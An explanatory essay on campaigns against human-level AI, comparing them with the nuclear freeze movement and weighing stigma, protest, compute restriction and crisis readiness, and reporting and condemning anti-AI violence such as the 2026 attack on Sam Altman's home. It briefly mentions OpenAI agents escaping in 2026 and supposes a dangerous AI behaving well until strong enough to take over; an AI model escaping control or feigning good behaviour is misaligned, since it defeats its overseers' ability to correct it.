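Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Fortune thought their ban was unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democratic leaders could now allow a vote on it, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The milder bills with Republican sponsors have a better chance. Irreplaceable, the group behind the "Freeze AI Now" campaign, plans to press a new president for its law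 in 2029, after Trump's term ends that January.

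## Which strategies could work

Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the 1980s American campaign against the nuclear arms race. That campaign is the best available test of whether public pressure can make rival governments stop building something dangerous. Other peaceful strategies for opponents of human-level AI include trying to make the work shameful, obstruct it, cut off its supplies or prepare for a crisis that changes people's minds.

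### The nuclear freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg was a defence researcher and doctoral student who had been speaking to American peace groups since 1975. Several of them already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told these groups in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too.

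Forsberg's four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. It proposed an "immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons (quoted in *The SDI*, a history of the campaign's later years). Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have to give up anything it already had, and Forsberg considered the two arsenals about equal, so neither would fall behind. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon, which drew their supporters into technical arguments. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends the freeze as a model for opponents of AI, partly because it was so simple.

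Forsberg planned to win over peace groups, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. Some supporters in western Massachusetts went to the ballot sooner. Led by Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, they collected more than 12,000 signatures and put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. It won 59% of the vote, according to Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022). Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large military build-up, won the presidency the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan.

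Officials in the new administration then frightened people into joining by talking about winning a nuclear war. One said that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, though one estimate is 750,000. That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on the freeze, which gave about a third of the American electorate a say. It lost only in Arizona and three of the localities. Polls in 1983 found that, on average, 72% of Americans were in favour and 20% against.

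White House memos that Maar found show how seriously officials took the freeze campaign. One aide, Red Cavaney, advised against mocking supporters, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another, James Cicconi, wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to co-opt part of the movement. In public, Reagan said foreign agents had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. Officials also tried to separate religious conservatives from secular activists by talking about abortion and school prayer, as Peterson (2011) describes in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*. The coalition against superintelligence could split in the same way, since it includes Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else.

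In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. Maar thinks this took away the freeze campaign's momentum by offering safety without a freeze. An AI company could make a similar offer by promising that better safety software would soon make a pause unnecessary. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that May, but amendments had made it so muddled that it restrained nothing, and the Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 election and lost in a landslide. The two superpowers never negotiated a freeze.

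### What the freeze changed

Wittner nevertheless gives the movement much of the credit for the disarmament treaties that followed. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The next year he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, often met leaders of the Western peace movement and said he had absorbed its demands. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were reducing their arsenals.

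George H. W. Bush, Reagan's successor, credited the military build-up instead. In 1992 he said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," a remark Wittner quotes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Gorbachev and two other Soviet officials denied that American strength had intimidated them. Peterson doesn't accept that either Reagan or the movement triumphed. He thinks Wittner overlooks the campaign's failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term, and points out that the build-up continued throughout.

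Other explanations leave the campaign out almost entirely. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan had a change of heart in late 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a NATO exercise put some Soviet aircraft on alert, and he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* disputes this and says he had intended for years to arm first and negotiate afterwards.

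The dates favour Wittner's account of Reagan's statements and Peterson's account of the treaties he signed. Reagan started calling nuclear war unwinnable well before the events Fischer describes, while his aides were discussing how to borrow the movement's language. But the main treaties came after Gorbachev took power, when the campaign was already shrinking. Even if Fischer is right, the movement could have had an indirect influence, because Cortright thinks it helped bring about films like *The Day After*.

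More direct evidence comes from Congress, which held up funding for the MX, a new long-range missile, in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. Cortright says a separate five-year campaign helped cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50.

Protesters may also have shaped a treaty by accident. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would keep medium-range missiles in Europe. History News Network reports that the American official Richard Burt told an activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Officials had adopted it to weaken the protests, and many observers thought those officials expected Moscow to refuse. Gorbachev accepted something very close to it in a 1987 treaty.

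The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote his dissertation on the nuclear freeze campaign, concludes in *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026) that the outcome was "both less and more" than most activists had imagined. Governments did not freeze their arsenals, but they later made cuts that went far beyond a freeze.

This is encouraging for Owen, who wants a pause until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe, but the treaty on medium-range missiles came seven years and eight months after Forsberg's *Call*. At the same pace, an AI treaty would come in April 2034, counting from Irreplaceable's start in August 2026.

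An AI freeze would also be harder to negotiate. Forsberg could offer the United States and the Soviet Union equality, but a freeze on AI at today's level would preserve American companies' lead, so China would want something in return. Many voters who worry about AI also use it at work, so they would have something to give up, unlike the voters who wanted fewer missiles.

### Making AI work shameful

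The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral disgust could delay human-level AI more than regulation could. He expected people to turn against AI when it took their jobs, produced fake pornography of people they knew, or helped someone commit a massacre. They would then see AI research as evil, not just risky.

Miller thought this would make researchers leave AI companies, since they are used to admiration and could easily find work in video games or cybersecurity. He expected investors to sell their shares to avoid being associated with the industry, and suppliers, from law firms to caterers, to refuse its business. Politicians would find it easier to pass laws against the work, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting colleagues who carried on in secret.

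His best example is human cloning, which governments banned quickly because most people already found it repulsive and very few scientists wanted to be known for attempting it. But cloning a person would have made little money. Cigarette companies have stayed profitable through decades of disapproval, and investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 even though its staff had said publicly that AI might kill everyone.

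It is also hard to shame only the people who train AI models. Owen, who tests models for a non-profit, might be shamed just as much. Some online supporters of a halt have suggested that an effective movement might have to tell young people not to work on AI safety either. If it did, researchers would do less of the safety work that Owen hopes to use a pause for.

Disgust also persists after the danger is gone. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* cites a 2015 survey in which 39% of American adults thought genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. Among members of a large American scientific association, 88% thought it was safe to eat. If researchers proved that a superintelligence was safe, a public that had learned to regard it as evil might still refuse it. That would satisfy Ruth, the illustrator who would reject the machine even if it were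 safe, but not Owen.

A narrower taboo would suit him better. Engineers could come to regard training a more powerful model without outside tests as a disgrace, as doctors regard experimenting on patients without consent. Most AI work would remain respectable, and developers could meet the standard. But the taboo would work only where colleagues shared it, and disapproval in San Francisco may not influence a researcher in Shenzhen.

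### Breaking the law peacefully

Stop AI's members block doors because arrests attract attention that a lawful march might not get. PauseAI worries that people will dislike the blockade and blame everyone who wants a halt. When a movement's extreme wing changes how much support its moderate wing has, scholars call this a radical flank effect. It could help or harm PauseAI.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with about 2,800 people. In the animal rights experiment, participants first read about a group that either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, which included blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over meat lorries, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other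 experiment repeated this with climate groups, and its radical activists damaged property and threw stones at oil company employees' cars.

In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more if they had just read about radical tactics. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, and people identified with it more. The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

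Only radical tactics reliably helped the moderates. Extreme demands, such as an end to all fossil fuels within a year, did little for them. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban will not make PauseAI's proposed pause look modest, but Stop AI's blockades might.

The experiments probably overstate how well this strategy works, as Simpson and colleagues partly acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast vivid, and no opponent told them the groups were really the same. A journalist could easily say that about PauseAI and Stop AI, since Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI. The tactics they read about were also much rougher than sitting in a doorway, so a peaceful blockade might have a weaker effect or none.

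Activists who want mass disruption often cite the "3.5% rule". The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that every campaign in their data succeeded if at least 3.5% of the population took part in sustained protest. Extinction Rebellion, one of whose early organisers co-founded Pull the Plug, built much of its strategy on this finding. In *Social movements and the misuse of research* (2020), Matthews, a member of Extinction Rebellion, argues that it was wrong to apply the figure to a policy change in a democracy, because most of the campaigns were trying to overthrow autocratic governments.

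An autocrat may fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but an elected government can wait for a protest to end. About a million people marched through London in February 2003 to oppose the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth says the 3.5% figure describes past movements and is not a recipe. Bahrain's uprising, which began in 2011, failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it. Most successful non-violent mass movements never reached 3.5% of the population. In *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025), Meyer adds that the data depend on accounts of very different movements in many languages and kinds of media.

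To reach the 3.5% threshold, a movement against human-level AI would need about 2.4 million people in Britain or 12 million in the United States. The 1982 anti-nuclear march in Central Park worried the president with about 0.4% of Americans. Opponents of human-level AI therefore have little reason to treat 3.5% as a target, and even a protest that large in London could not restrict a laboratory in California or Beijing.

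### Cutting off chips, power and workers

Training a leading model requires advanced chips, which very few firms can make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. A few governments could therefore restrict the world's supply.

The United States showed that restricting access to the most advanced AI chips is practical when it banned their export to China in October 2022. But the ban had limits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, partly because its engineers had found ways to get more out of limited computing power. Unlike a pause, the ban was also meant to help the United States win the AI race, and it gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips.

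Local campaigns try to block data centres, and in November 2026 they won nearly all of their ballot measures. How much that delays AI depends on how fast computing power is growing. Suppose the amount available for the largest models quadruples every year. If campaigners reduced it to a fraction 1/*k* of what it would have been, each new model would arrive later by

log *k* ÷ log 4 years.

Halving the supply (*k* = 2) would delay developers by six months, and cutting it by three-quarters would delay them by a year. A ten-year delay would require cutting the supply by a factor of about a million.

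Better methods would shorten these delays. Unlike a one-off cut, a fixed cap on total computing power would put developers further behind their plans every year. Town councils cannot impose such a cap, because a company that loses one site can build on another, but the governments that control the chip supply could.

Building AI also depends on workers. Researchers could refuse to train new models, and electricians could refuse to wire data centres. But the electricians would be giving up good jobs over a danger that many of them have not thought about, and their unions often support new data centres because of those jobs. Companies can also replace strikers more easily if the work can move abroad.

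### Being ready for a crisis

PauseAI expects the decisive moment to come suddenly. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause:

1. Enough public demand that leaders gain by signing.
2. Agreement among experts and officials that a pause is the responsible choice.
3. Political will in several major powers.
4. A worked-out technical and legal plan.
5. An organisation able to turn a shocking event into political action.

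They hope PauseAI can help with public demand, political will and the response to a crisis, and they leave expert consensus and the detailed plan mostly to others. They argue that the organisation has to exist before the crisis because the opportunity to change policy will be brief.

Two earlier movements support the strategy of organising before a crisis. Randall Forsberg published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* seven months before Reagan's election, so people who became frightened in 1981 already had a proposal to support and local groups to join. Opposition to nuclear power began in the late 1960s, and its demonstrations peaked after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. However, people remember these movements because the crises happened, and nobody has counted the groups that prepared for a crisis that never came.

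Preparation also helps only if people connect the event with the right danger. If a stolen AI model shut down a hospital's computers, ministers would want better security for hospital computers, and PauseAI would have to persuade them quickly that the real problem is the training of stronger models. A draft law and a member in every constituency would improve its chances. But PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, so for now it can do little to create political will in China.

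### Whether preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

If people will support a ban only after something goes wrong, safety researchers who prevent small accidents might be making a large one more likely. The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates the problem with a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder for the friend to refuse.

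The example assumes that she will definitely fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that the chalk will take her higher. Owen would dispute the first assumption. He thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but that doesn't show that nobody ever will. Some safety research may be more like a rope than chalk. The friend can also tell her to come down, which is what supporters of a pause are doing.

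The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related argument with less certainty. They suggest that preventing accidents removes warnings that might alarm a complacent public, so it may be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win a ban. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, summarises and criticises this argument.

Whether preventing accidents backfires depends on how much accidents raise the chance of a ban. Suppose safety work cuts the risk that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 15%, but also lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 20% because people feel less alarmed. If a ban would remove the risk altogether, the overall risk is 12% with the safety work (80% of 15%) and 14% without it (70% of 20%), so prevention still helps. It would backfire only if letting the accidents happen raised the chance of a ban above 40%. In the climber's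 case, the safety work does not reduce the risk at all, so any fall in the chance of a ban makes things worse.

There is little reason to expect accidents to be so persuasive. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a company could describe a small accident as a glitch it had already fixed, while a very large one might come too late for a ban to help. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, giving no warning.

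The moral objection to allowing AI accidents in order to win support for a ban is more serious. Suppose a campaigner finds that a hospital's AI model sometimes recommends a fatal dose of a common drug. If he keeps quiet, a few patients will die and the newspapers may turn against AI. Those patients did not agree to die for a campaign, and the ban might never come. Allowing an accident he could have stopped is quite different from using one that has already happened.

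Owen could also report the fault and publish what he found, which would be better. A near miss can frighten people without killing anyone. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, but members of Congress introduced the kill switch bill within days of the disclosure.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose building opposition around job losses instead of accidents. They expect rapid automation to anger workers everywhere at once, and unions to demand an international ban that would incidentally protect everyone from extinction. If jobs disappeared slowly, workers might blame themselves for not retraining, and governments could calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that risk advocates might do better to let automation speed up, or even encourage it, and to oppose measures that would reduce the harm to workers, such as a universal basic income.

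The threshing-machine riots of 1830 support part of this, because the machines seem to have caused less unrest near towns that offered other work. But Ruth has already lost her livelihood. If she learned that some safety researchers had wanted her to lose it so that she would be angry enough to march, she would be right never to trust them again. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan is ethically dubious and might backfire if the public heard about it. They also warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely, either of which would make a treaty harder to reach.

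They think allowing automation is still more acceptable than allowing accidents, since society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. This is a fair defence of a firm that wants to save money, but a weaker one of someone who wants the workers to suffer because their suffering is useful.

### Technologies that people have restrained

People have held back several technologies that they could have used much more. Three of them show which conditions make restraint easier.

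European opposition to genetically modified crops was strong enough that the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, which cost them little because shoppers saw no benefit in the new food. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban farmers from growing the crops, and more than half have done so. Farmers in North and South America kept planting them, and Europe still imports modified soya to feed its animals.

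Human reproductive cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many later clones of other animals died young or had serious defects. Nineteen European countries signed a ban within a year, and dozens of countries now prohibit the practice. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Da Rui and Fournes note that governments acted without a strong public campaign, but they think AI will need one because the incentives to keep developing it are much greater.

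Accidents can greatly reduce public support for a technology, and *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* cites research finding that Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster did so for nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. France kept most of its reactors and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. In the United States, high costs did at least as much as protest to stop construction, though protesters had helped bring about some of the rules that raised those costs. Limiting nuclear power may also have been a mistake, since it has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity.

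| | Profit | Military value | Visible harm | Ease of detection | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modified crops in Europe** | Moderate | None | Very little | Easy, by testing plants | One country or the EU, for its own fields |
| **Human cloning** | Small | None | Dead and deformed animals | Hard in a private clinic | Nearly all, though one cheat would do limited harm |
| **Nuclear power** | Large in theory, often poor in practice | Some, through shared materials and skills | Rare but dramatic accidents | Very easy | One, for its own reactors |
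| **Human-level AI** | Enormous | Very high | Lost jobs and break-ins so far, but not the worst harm | Fairly easy for huge data centres, hard for copied models | Every state able to train a leading model |

Profit and military value are bigger obstacles for opponents of human-level AI than they were for opponents of the three technologies in the table. None of those technologies would have decided a war or made so much money for so many powerful companies. The nuclear freeze campaign is a better comparison on military value. The American and Soviet governments agreed to large arms cuts only after one of them had a leader who badly wanted cuts.

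AI also differs from nuclear power in that a national ban does not protect the country's own people. An Italian who feared a meltdown was somewhat safer once Italy had closed its reactors. But an Italian ban on superintelligence would not stop a dangerous one built in another country from killing Italians along with everyone else. A national law is therefore only part of what AI campaigners need, whereas opponents of nuclear power could stop campaigning once they had won one.

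AI is causing more visible harm, which may make it easier to restrain than it was in 2023. But most of that harm comes from systems already in use, so voters may ask for compensation or safer products instead of a halt to development.

AI compares best on detection, at least for now, because inspectors could find a huge data centre more easily than a cloning clinic. This advantage will not last if developers keep learning to do the same work with fewer chips. Inspectors might need to monitor a few dozen sites under an agreement signed in 2027, but thousands if negotiations moved at the pace of the nuclear treaties and ended in 2034.

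## Violence and sabotage

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by 2028 would think a treaty signed in 2034 was too late. Nearly all people with this view lobby, march or write, but someone who also thought lawful campaigning was hopeless might consider violence. Theodore Kaczynski, who carried out a bombing campaign against modern technology, had given up on lawful reform, though he objected mainly to the loss of freedom, not the risk of extinction.

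### Earlier attacks on scientists

From 1978 until his arrest in 1996, Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, attacked people he associated with technology. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) puts the toll at three dead and 23 injured. *The Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's manifesto in 1995, after he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper published it.

Kaczynski claimed in the manifesto that nobody can reform industrial technology because its parts depend on each other. In his view, a society can't keep modern medicine and give up the chemistry and computing behind it. He argued that each new device looks worth having on its own, but people lose their freedom through the sum of many such choices. He thought reformers could delay this but never reverse it, and concluded that only a revolution against the whole industrial system would work.

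Kaczynski's bombs did not slow the computer industry, and he was too quick to conclude that a system that is difficult to reform is impossible to reform. Governments have restricted human cloning and genetically modified crops without giving up fertility medicine or tractors. PauseAI's programme depends on this kind of selective restraint being possible, so it contradicts the belief that led Kaczynski to violence.

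In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a technological university near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individualists Tending Towards the Wild claimed responsibility, citing Kaczynski and a fear that self-copying nanotechnology would consume the earth, much as Joy had warned in 2000. Lubrano attributes the killing of a Mexican nanotechnology scientist that year to the same group, but this is disputed. The network went on to claim 48 attacks before it faded, though it had reason to exaggerate because it wanted to be feared.

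### The break-up of Stop AI

Stop AI committed itself to non-violence when it began blocking OpenAI's doors. In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall. He thought that people who become too frightened "just kind of shut down", and he wanted the group to talk about more than extinction. Morgan reports that Sam Kirchner, one of the two founders, apparently saw this as a retreat and stormed out of a planning meeting that November. Kirchner came back to ask for access to the group's money, and when he didn't get it he allegedly hit Hall several times on the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him.

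Kirchner then disappeared. A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI laboratories, and on 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) quotes a vaguer message to staff, which said he had "expressed interest" in harming employees. Stop AI's members told Morgan they knew of no specific threat, though *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* (Wilkins) reports that the group also said Hall had feared Kirchner might get a weapon. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

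### Attacks and threats in 2026

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. The federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for the murder of AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to court documents, he had written about "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026).

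These accusations have not been proven in court. Federal prosecutors charged him with an explosives offence and a firearms offence, and state prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. She told a court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and the prosecution complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough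 evidence for a trial.

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both protest groups, but each says he was never a member. PauseAI told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." After the attack this sounds like a threat, but a volunteer recruiting for a march could have written it too. On Stop AI's public forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone told him firmly that it would. Police later looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is weak evidence of a plot.

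Four days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre in his district. His eight-year-old son was inside. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers" (Angelo, 2026, *A councilmember backed a data center project*). A week later, the police had not named a suspect or a motive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The note suggests anger about a local building project and does not mention superintelligence.

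Other incidents are harder to classify. Gunfire struck Altman's house within days of the petrol bomb, but Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, gives no motive for the shooting. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found records of several threats to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one case, a man walked into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed and that he had come to warn somebody. In another, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over something he said had been stolen. Neither man is known to have belonged to a campaign against AI.

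In Europe, anarchist groups have attacked property more often than people. Lubrano describes an arson attack in November 2025 on the site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris, and an attack on Berlin's power supply in early 2026 that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The groups that claimed responsibility complained of surveillance, the war in Gaza, and data centres' energy use. Lubrano sees such attacks as the work of separate groups and individuals choosing similar targets, rather than a coordinated international campaign, and warns that nobody has a complete count of the attacks.

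### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

After the shooting in Indianapolis, The Daily Wire's *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous* asked whether the movement against AI had a "limiting principle". If a company is about to kill everyone, the reasoning goes, stopping it is self-defence and almost anything is allowed. Kirchner had come close to saying this in a press release, quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, in which he compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved.

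Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI "panic", told Goldman that Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American organisation never advocates violence. But she said that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if no one calls for an attack.

A warning of extinction doesn't by itself justify violence. To think it does, a person must also believe that lawful action will fail, that an attack would succeed, and that it is right to kill people for what they might build. Many Americans believe that abortion kills children, and almost all of them oppose attacking doctors, but anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least 11 people in the United States since 1993. This suggests that an overwhelmingly peaceful movement can still have a few members or admirers who conclude that violence is justified, so Weiss-Blatt's worry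 is reasonable even though the reasoning that would lead them there is bad.

The evidence from AI itself is thin. If the court documents are accurate, Moreno-Gama's writings show that he had absorbed the warnings, but one case cannot show whether he would have attacked a different target without them. Kirchner's friends said he was under great stress and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. The European saboteurs and whoever shot at Gibson's house evidently acted for reasons other than extinction risk. AI companies also contribute to the alarm. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so if people who issue such warnings are responsible for violence, he is partly responsible too.

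The belief that lawful action is useless may contribute more to violence than the belief that AI is dangerous. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that describing AI's spread as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Executives who tell the public that nothing can stop AI therefore encourage that belief, which Kaczynski shared. So does a campaigner who says that everyone will be dead by 2027, because that leaves no time to pass a law. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to stop making such predictions.

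None of this shows that people should stop warning about AI. If the danger is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than the warnings do. Critics who doubt the danger can say so without blaming those who believe in it for a crime. Speakers can describe the danger honestly, admit how uncertain the timing is, and tell listeners what they can lawfully do about it.

### The case against attacking anyone

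Even if Owen, the safety researcher who wants a pause, thought there was a 20% chance that a laboratory's work would kill everyone, he could not claim self-defence if he attacked its staff. Ordinary rules of self-defence allow force only against an immediate threat, and only when nothing milder would stop it. An engineer who may train a dangerous model next year is not attacking anybody, and some of her colleagues, like Leila, took the job to make the models safer. A speaker at a Stop AI vigil in December 2025 made a simpler moral point, praying for the employees of AI companies and calling their lives "sacred and important too".

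An attack would also fail to stop AI development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it named an interim chief executive the same day, and the company still had its chips, models and several hundred researchers. Killing an executive would not remove them, and rival companies in other countries would carry on. The remaining developers would probably tighten their security, which would make it harder for inspectors, journalists and whistleblowers to learn what they were doing.

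Violence can harm campaigners who had no part in it. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's house was attacked, and she had to answer questions about the suspect. The knitters' bill was also set back after two men shot a hosier in 1812. In the experiments on the radical flank effect, radical tactics slightly helped moderate groups, but those experiments did not test the response to a real attempted murder.

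### Private attacks and public enforcement

Yudkowsky's 2023 article is the obvious text for critics to cite, because in it he argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a worldwide moratorium. But he was addressing governments, and he did not ask readers to attack anyone.

Someone can support an enforced ban on superintelligence and condemn the attack on Altman's house without contradiction, even though all laws ultimately depend on force. If a factory owner ignores a ban on asbestos for long enough, police will close the factory. But legislators publish the ban beforehand, voters can replace the legislators, and the owner can challenge the ban in court or avoid the police altogether by obeying it. A man who attacks an executive at home decides the rule, the verdict and the punishment himself, and he gives his victim no way to comply.

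Yudkowsky's airstrike is a harder case than the asbestos factory. A country that never joined the treaty has not accepted its rules, and the United Nations Charter generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A strike could also kill people inside the data centre. Yudkowsky can fairly be described as prepared to accept acts of war in some circumstances, but he did not endorse private violence.

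When governments refuse to act, private citizens don't gain the authority to use force, because that authority comes from the public decision they want to skip. Ruth could also argue that citizens must act in the government's place against a machine she considers degrading, and so could anyone else who had lost a vote.

### What the groups do about it

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and lawbreaking. Elmore says her organisation also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. After OpenAI's lockdown, the organisation acknowledged that it had worked with Kirchner on a lawful protest in February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI. In its statement, quoted in the forum discussion *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said its mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

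Stop AI faced a more difficult situation and mostly handled it well. It expelled a founder, one of its members reported him to the police, and the group told the public why it was worried. Its response also included the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which one participant in the forum discussion considered inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. Members of Extinction Rebellion have since been mentoring the group, which has tried to build a culture in which activists look after each other.

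Expulsion protects a group's reputation better than it protects the public. A person who leaves loses contact with the people most likely to notice that he is in trouble, as happened with Kirchner. Stop AI's answer to Moreno-Gama was correct, but it ended the conversation, and he allegedly carried out the attack several months later. Volunteers can't treat psychosis, but they can ask a newcomer who worries them whether he is all right and call for help. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks non-violent organising matters even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

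### Treating critics as extremists

Lubrano wants better protection for people and infrastructure, but warns governments and companies against confusing lawful critics with terrorists. Many anti-technology extremists believe that a technological elite uses machines to watch and control everyone, and heavy surveillance of peaceful campaigners would seem to confirm that belief. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism".

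Surveillance would also be inefficient. Suppose 10,000 people use forums critical of AI and one of them will attack somebody. A monitoring system that detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 100 harmless people and have a one-in-ten chance of missing the attacker. The police could sensibly follow up a specific threat, but they would learn very little from knowing that someone had joined PauseAI.

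Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. Anthropic has good reason to look for threats, given those its staff have received. But if the system tracks activism in general, it will mostly collect information about people trying to change the law, including some who want to regulate Anthropic.

Governments can make a similar mistake by assuming all the violence comes from one political side. Lubrano objects to a new American counter-terrorism strategy that makes far-left terrorism a priority. Anarchists commit much of the sabotage in Europe, but far-right "eco-fascists" have also attacked phone networks. Neither the shooting in Indianapolis nor the attack on Altman's house has a known link to any organised network, and an agency that watched only anarchists would have had no reason to notice a 20-year-old in Texas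 writing about extinction.
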